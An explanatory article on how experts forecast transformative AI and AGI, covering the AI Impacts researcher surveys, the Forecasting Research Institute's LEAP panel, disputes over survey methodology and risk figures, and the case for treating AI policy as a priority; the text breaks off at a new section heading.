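# How far experts think AI will transform society, and whether AI policy is among the most important policy areas

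## What "transformative" means and what is claimed about AI policy

Transformative artificial intelligence (transformative AI) is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, or larger. For more than a decade researchers have asked experts whether and when such AI will arrive, and whether it will do good or harm. The answers range from a modest rise in productivity to human extinction. Many people argue from such answers that AI policy, meaning what governments and international bodies do about AI, belongs among the most important policy areas. Others look at the same answers and reject that conclusion. (Many writers say "AI governance" for much the same thing.)

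### Measures of a large effect

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions. The first is that it can do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that causes such a transition. The second is that it can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or accounted for more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. The third is that a technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main cause of the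 transition. None of these conditions requires a human-like mind. For example, a system that could only read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough.

Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition take it to mean something weaker, partly because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". Other writers also use the word for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposed three levels, all of which involve change that even a motivated group could not in practice undo. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Plain "transformative" AI would change most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change comparable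 to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only this last level matches Karnofsky's definition, so an economist who compares AI to electricity may call it transformative and still expect far less change than Karnofsky means.

An economy that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2.5% a year that takes about 28 years, and at 15% about five. After twenty years the slower economy is 1.6 times its original size and the faster one is 16 times. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasters often quantify "transformative" as a tenfold acceleration of growth. Starting from 2.5%, that would mean a doubling about every three years. One extra percentage point of growth would cut the doubling time from 28 years to 20, which would be a great success for economic policy but far short of Karnofsky's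 threshold.

Economists often prefer to use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The usual textbook equation is *Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, α is capital's share of income, and *A* is TFP. A firm's TFP rises by 2% if it makes 2% more with the same staff and machines, but may not change if the extra output comes only from buying more machines. So a boom in building data centres can increase national output for some years without raising TFP.

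Neither measure captures effects on politics, war or daily life. The statistician Nate Silver proposed a broader yardstick, the Technological Richter Scale, in the book *On the Edge*; Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, reproduces Silver's wording for all ten levels. As with earthquakes, each level is supposed to be ten times as powerful as the one below it and about ten times as rare. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower. The upper levels look like this:

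| Level | Silver's description, in brief | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Important within its product category | A leading brand of windscreen wiper |
| 6 | Disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (low 6), the video recorder (high 6) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
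| 9 | Among the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked a panel of experts to place AI on this scale. The factor of ten between levels is hard to take literally because impact has no unit. Silver put the blockchain at 7 and the microwave oven at 6, but when Mowshowitz polled readers, the blockchain lost heavily to inventions from level 6. A more serious problem is that two people could agree on everything AI will do and still give it different scores. Silver places nuclear weapons at 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, whereas Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them as the example for their lowest level because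 they changed mainly one domain. Still, the scale separates an effect like electricity's (8) from one like agriculture's (9), and Karnofsky's threshold is at about 9.

### Artificial general intelligence

The other term that surveys rely on, artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes what a system can do. It broadly means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all non-physical work, but precise definitions differ considerably. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, describes it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this is not general at all, because it uses humans as the measure and leaves out physical tasks such as moving around. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard as the versatility and proficiency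 of a well-educated adult, and scored AI systems on tests that psychologists use for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory was among the worst gaps.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey defined AGI in a way that someone could in principle check. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This test is demanding because it covers every such occupation. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and scientists but failed at one office job would not count as AGI, though it could easily be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

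As of December 2026, the leading AI models work as agents that carry out long series of steps on their own, sometimes in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models improved quickly during the year. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the longest software tasks that any model could complete with 80% reliability took human experts about an hour and a half. By 8 May, the evaluation group METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. These changes do not yet amount to a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

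### The first surveys

Polls of this kind go back at least to the 1970s, but most later ones follow the form of Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers sent a questionnaire to 549 people and got 170 answers. They polled four groups: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. On average, respondents put a 31% chance on a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity, including 18 points for "existential catastrophe". The average for existential catastrophe was 24% among the AGI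 conference participants and 8% among the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer to find out whether sceptics in general had stayed away, but only three replied, too few to tell.

Researchers later sought larger and less self-selected samples. The research group AI Impacts began surveying machine-learning researchers in 2016, using a stricter definition of "high-level machine intelligence" than earlier surveys had. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed people from the 2016 survey in 2019 and found that their forecasts for human-level AI had changed little. The questions changed too. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked about five scenarios of transformative AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the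 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), known as LEAP. The institute asks the same people each month about what AI can do, how firms and workers adopt it, and how it affects society.

### Who the experts are

The experts in this debate have different kinds of expertise. AI researchers know what current systems can do and what stands in the way of better ones. They have no special knowledge of how economies absorb a technology, and few have a record as forecasters. Karnofsky suspected that most survey answers were "essentially off-the-cuff". He could not tell which way that would bias them, because enthusiasts may be more likely to reply, but respondents may also fail to account for how fast their field is growing.

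Economists know how earlier technologies spread and how to measure their effects, but they mostly rely on others' forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably affects society. AI researchers usually forecast the capability and economists the effects, which explains some apparent disagreements. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains lagged by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electricity is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will lag, and neither AI researchers nor economists know how long that will be.

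Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. LEAP includes 60 of them. They earned their records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Those records are better evidence of judgement than any other group has, but they come mostly from questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody knows how far the skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Policy specialists understand what legislatures, regulators and treaties can achieve. That knowledge matters most for judging whether policy could change the outcome, while forecasting the date of AGI doesn't draw on it.

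When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, some AI company leaders expected AGI within one to four years. Murphy and colleagues report that the great majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings about superintelligence. Inside knowledge could explain the gap, since leaders see unreleased systems and know their own spending plans, but so could self-interest, since they raise money on the strength of what they predict.

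### The claim about AI policy

The political scientist Allan Dafoe put the case for priority early. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, wrote that advanced AI "may be the most important global issue of the 21st century". In a video, Big Think's *How will we govern super-powerful AI?*, Dafoe went further and called its governance "the most important issue facing the world today". Company leaders now say similar things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in the essay *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) that AI "fundamentally reshapes the entire policy landscape", as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics. A more cautious version, that AI policy is *among* the most important policy areas, is the priority claim. It rests on a chain of premises:

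1. AI's effects on society will be very large, or there is at least a serious chance of it.
2. Those effects could be very bad or very good.
3. Policy can change which of these happens.
4. Governments need to act early for policy to work.
5. They and others do too little about AI at present, compared with other policy areas.

The argument for prioritizing AI doesn't require certainty about the size of its effects. Karnofsky made AI a major priority because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Surveys can help estimate that kind of probability and show how likely experts think a disaster or a great benefit is.

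They help much less with the rest of the chain. Dafoe thinks the right institutions could radically reduce the risks and plausibly eliminate them, but this is a judgement, and he does not test any particular institution. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that probability. If one policy would lower it to 15% and another would leave it unchanged, the forecast gives no reason to prefer either.

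Dafoe asks the reader to imagine a laboratory that realises it could reach superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations and persuasion within 6 to 24 months. A government that began to think about institutions only then would probably be too late. But in the Big Think video, Dafoe warns against very hard rules at the beginning, because they can bind people who will later know more. The need to prepare early therefore doesn't by itself justify strict early regulation.

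The premise that AI policy is neglected goes out of date fastest. In 2018 Dafoe called the problem "strikingly neglected", partly because the harms would fall across borders and generations. The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2025) still saw a "fairly limited amount of work" on the risks when it decided to concentrate on AGI. A year later Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing advanced models and a policy framework on job displacement, and Amodei promised to back both with substantial money. Judging how neglected AI policy is now requires counting such efforts and deciding whether they are the right kind.

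Ranking AI policy against other policy areas requires estimating, for each one, how much is at stake, how much difference policy could make, and how much work governments and others already do. Even a complete answer about AI would not settle the ranking, because a machine-learning researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI has said nothing about pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, and has no special knowledge of them. The evidence needed also depends on how many areas count as "among the most important", since it takes far less to put AI policy in the top twenty than in the top three.

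## What surveys of AI researchers have found

The best-known figures on what AI researchers expect come from surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results do not seem to have come out. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", but a year later *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human opinion. The latest figures therefore show what researchers believed in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT launched.

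### Who took part

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every recent author whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%, compared with 738 people and 17% in 2022. The 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, which suggests that the two years can be compared despite the added venues.

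AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. In its invitation, it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because people who already worry about AI might be more eager to answer a survey about its dangers.

No respondent saw every question. The survey software assigned most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. As a result, 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for the full automation of labour. Random assignment makes each smaller group a fair sample of everyone who took part. It also makes it possible to test whether a question's wording affects the answers. If two groups see different wordings of the same question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be responsible.

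### From three answers to a forecast

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to leave aside work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

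Imagine a researcher who gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (These were the median answers to the three questions, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data.) Three points leave open what the researcher thinks about all the other years, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them. They used the gamma distribution, in which the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

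*F*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/θ) d*x* / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*)

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(*k*), the gamma function, makes the total probability equal 1. A computer looks for the values of *k* and θ that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the three answers. For the imagined researcher, *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fit well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates. The curve also gives about 24% within 10 years and 80% within 40, which the researcher did not have to estimate.

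The next step is to average everyone's curves, year by year. Suppose the first researcher's curve gives 50% for 2043, and two others give 4% and 75%. The average for that year is 43%. Averaging every year this way produces a combined curve, and the published date is the year in which that curve reaches 50%. So "a 50% chance by 2047" doesn't mean that half of researchers expected HLMI by 2047, and perhaps nobody named that year.

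A few respondents entered enormous numbers, so averaging the years themselves would be misleading. For the time until a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass exactly through a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski found that the worst fits distort what people said. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that match all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed. Using the median of the curves instead of the mean changed it much more, and he had very little confidence that either was the better choice.

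### When researchers expected human-level AI

In October 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates came forward by an average of one year.

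The forecast for full automation of labour was far later, with a 50% chance only by 2116. The survey defined this as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. This is puzzling. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation ought to come at the same time as HLMI or earlier, yet the forecasts put it 69 years later. The gap exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but researchers as a group did. The median answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show how far apart the groups were:

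| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and her colleagues do not know the reason. An earlier version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), lists several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have considered physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Before giving a date for full automation, they also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail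 salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a particular hard case may well have led them to give a later date.

Disruption to science can't explain much of the gap unless researchers were extremely pessimistic. Respondents who estimated probabilities for set periods gave a mean chance within 20 years of 35% for HLMI and 12% for full automation. For disruption alone to explain that difference, researchers would have to put the chance of science breaking down within 20 years at about two-thirds. The other explanations seem more likely, and they all imply that the answers depend on what the question brings to mind.

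Forecasts also depend heavily on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, but after 34 years among those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The imagined researcher's curve implies probabilities of about 24%, 50% and 80% for 10, 20 and 40 years, while respondents who were asked about those years gave median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so the published date of 2047 weights them equally. The effect can't explain away the shift since 2022, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

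Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and combines the answers. In that analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Experts disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. The combined figure is imperfect because it falls between two inconsistent sets of answers. But quoting only one result is worse, and writers who do so nearly always choose the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Of 20 articles Adamczewski examined that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the HLMI result, and one gave both.

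### How good or bad researchers expected it to be

Respondents also considered the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct, but gave only a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. So most researchers expected something close to transformative AI to follow HLMI eventually, though probably not immediately.

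The survey asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, while 59% of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. Across all respondents, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% gave at least 10%. The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, but the mean was 14% in 2022.

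Each respondent then answered one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| What the question asked about | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causing it at any time | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 10% | 51% |
| AI causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Most of this gap arises because people tend to answer with round numbers like 5% and 10%. If 47% of them say 10% or more, the median (the middle answer) is 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. Chance could produce that difference of four percentage points in groups of this size.

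The means are harder to reconcile. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the general question about extinction, but the mean for all extremely bad outcomes together was only 9%. Extinction is one of those outcomes, so its mean should not be the higher of the two, especially as the 9% figure assumes that HLMI arrives and the 16.2% figure doesn't. A likely reason is that dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people weigh a disaster against its alternatives, whereas a question about extinction alone mentions only the disaster.

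About 70% of respondents thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents were also asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. Of those who answered another question, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers who take the risk seriously may therefore still think that the public worries about the wrong things.

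The researchers were split on how fast AI should progress. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower than at present, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted, but asking about slowing or stopping is quite different from offering five speeds, and wording has affected answers to these surveys too much to trust the comparison.

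### Median, mean and share

The same survey answers can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on which statistic is reported. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The median is 5%, the mean is 9.3%, and four in ten give at least 10%, which is close to the real results. A writer could reassure readers by reporting that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, or alarm them by reporting that 40% of researchers see a risk of at least 10%.

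The mean is the natural choice for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe if every respondent is equally credible, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But a few high answers can raise the mean a lot. If the last researcher had said 90% instead of 40%, the mean would have risen to 14.3%, while the median and the share would have stayed the same. People who suspect that the highest answers are careless or ideological have a reason to prefer the median.

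The mean also changes little when low answers get even lower. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, even though the lower answer is a tenth as large. Adamczewski, who uses this example in discussing how to combine forecasts, notes that taking the geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% and 1.0%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the person who says 0.1% has a real basis for preferring it to 1%. The geometric mean also fails when someone answers 0%, as many respondents to the timing questions did.

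### The dispute over reliability

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and their opinions are unknown. If concerned researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate concern. Who responds can affect the results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who came to a public event at Harvard were asked almost the same extinction question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that such surveys include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could make the forecasts of HLMI too early.

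Grace answers the critics in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years because the software gave the rest a different version, not because the rest skipped it, as some critics thought. Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, so few people left in protest at the questions. Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, which limits how many could be AI safety campaigners. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought about those effects only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

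Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, and their median estimates of the risk of extinction were higher. Correcting for this group's lower response rate would make the results more alarming, whereas critics suspect the opposite.

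The 5% median is still uncertain. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of nonrespondents would have said the same, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%, and a ten-point gap between the two groups is quite possible. The broader finding that many researchers are worried is much more reliable. Even if nonrespondents were only half as likely as respondents to give a probability of 10% or more, over a fifth of everyone contacted would still give one that high.

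Another criticism is that people don't think carefully about such questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents it would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". Someone who considers a catastrophe very unlikely might type 5% even if a much smaller number would be closer to their view. Some evidence for this comes from the general public. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

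Grace replies that a person who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if only the 5% answers were mistakes. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, though reflection should have lowered them if the high numbers were careless. These are good replies to the idea that respondents hold a tiny probability and misreport it, but they work less well against the possibility that many have no definite probability in mind and choose 5% because it sounds like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". No one seems to have run the obvious experiment of trying the lightning examples on AI researchers.

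Grace concedes that the surveys can't separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the risk, since some respondents wrote in other dangers. News reports that researchers see "a 5% chance of extinction" therefore go beyond the data. The figure also varies between surveys. Grace and colleagues report that when *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

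Even a perfect sample of careful respondents would consist of experts in AI, not in forecasting, and on many questions their answers differ so widely that most of them must be far wrong. Grace accepts this but argues that the guesses are still useful. The surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, which people used to deny. Governments also have to act on some view of the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. She advises treating the results as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful analysis, rather than acting on the exact numbers. Rough estimates are enough to support the premise that there is a serious chance of very large effects, but a calculation whose answer depends on whether the risk is 2% or 10% needs better evidence than these surveys can provide.

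## Forecasts repeated over time and how they have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to avoid several weaknesses of one-off surveys. The institute pays panelists partly for accuracy and asks some questions again later. The panel has run since June 2025, long enough to show how opinions have shifted and to check some early forecasts.

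### How the panel works

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts: computer scientists who study AI, economists, people in the AI industry, and researchers at policy organisations. They looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors and technical staff at leading AI companies. The 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the American public answer the same questions.

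Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the recruiting lists joined, compared with 15% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Murphy and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of people who joined least often, and their main results did not change. But weighting can only correct for traits that researchers can observe in people who don't join, and they can't observe those people's opinions about AI.

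The survey's subject changes from month to month. Past rounds have covered science, robotics and the economy. The ninth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes. Panelists see past figures for each question and the rule the institute will use to settle the answer. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

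Payment depends on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by stating what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose a panelist believes an event has a 20% chance. Saying 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Saying 50% to be cautious gives 0.25, and saying 0% gives 0.20. The incentive is weaker for questions about 2040, because nobody can score them for many years.

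Asking the same people twice shows whether they have changed their minds. AI Impacts' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but most of the 2023 respondents had not taken part the year before, so a different mix of people may explain some of the shift. Repeated forecasts also build a record of accuracy. Murphy and colleagues plan to find out which panelists forecast the near future best and what those people expect in the long run.

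### How views of AI's impact have moved

In summer 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040, and it asked again in April and May 2026. In the second round experts on average gave 35% to level 8 (a technology of the century, like electricity), 24% to level 9 (like agriculture) and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers: 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of people who took part both times:

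| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, April/May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Although the average forecast rose only modestly, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a whole level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a whole level. Two separate surveys would have shown only the change in the average.

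Much of the movement was towards level 8. The share of experts who considered it the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8. The average expert's probability for level 9 or above, roughly Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI, rose only from 32% to 35%. So experts became more confident that AI will matter as much as electricity, but only slightly more confident that it will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution.

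In 2026, the institute also asked about AGI, using the demanding definition described earlier, under which a system must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panelists also forecast when this would happen, assuming it does. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

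The institute's headline gives the year 2050 without the condition that AGI arrives this century, which makes AGI sound nearer than experts think it is. If someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, their overall chance for 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The definition also leaves some doubt, because the institute describes AGI in a footnote as a system that outperforms the *top* human at the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which demands more skill but doesn't require success in every occupation.

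Experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 but gave level 9 or above a 35% chance by 2040. The first figure comes from medians and the second is a mean, so a minority with very high answers could explain part of the gap. Experts may also expect AI to rival agriculture in importance before it can do every office job.

Company leaders expect much faster progress, with human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Murphy and colleagues. The public expects less than experts do. In 2025 the median member of the public thought AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the median expert said 18%. The public is also less hopeful, with 42% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

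The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers hardly differ as groups, but people within each group disagree widely. Across all the questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, disagreement between people accounted for about half of the total variation. The similarity between groups supports the idea that AI researchers and economists often seem to disagree only because they usually answer different questions.

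### The error in the scenario question

The panel's first round included a question about three scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The institute reported their answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

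The share of the panel expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that the scenario happens. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, should answer 25%. A second panelist, who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and that everyone will recognise it if it comes, should give the same answer, because the average share they expect is also 25%. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares treating these answers as probabilities to reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning the election.

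By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it doesn't change the answers already given. If the people who wrote the survey confused a share with a probability, some respondents probably did too, and nobody can tell how many.

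The institute used the awkward wording because no outside fact will settle whether progress was "rapid", but it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and pay people for predicting them. The AGI question also depends on a later vote, but avoids the confusion by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario included robots that load dishwashers in some homes and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists had no separate option for less progress than this, and such a high minimum may have made fast progress seem normal. Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's designers, replied that the slow scenario was also the best match for anything slower, and that some panelists thought it had already come true. In the slow scenario, AI still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems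 in 2030, but by the autumn of 2026 this was no longer true in mathematics.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

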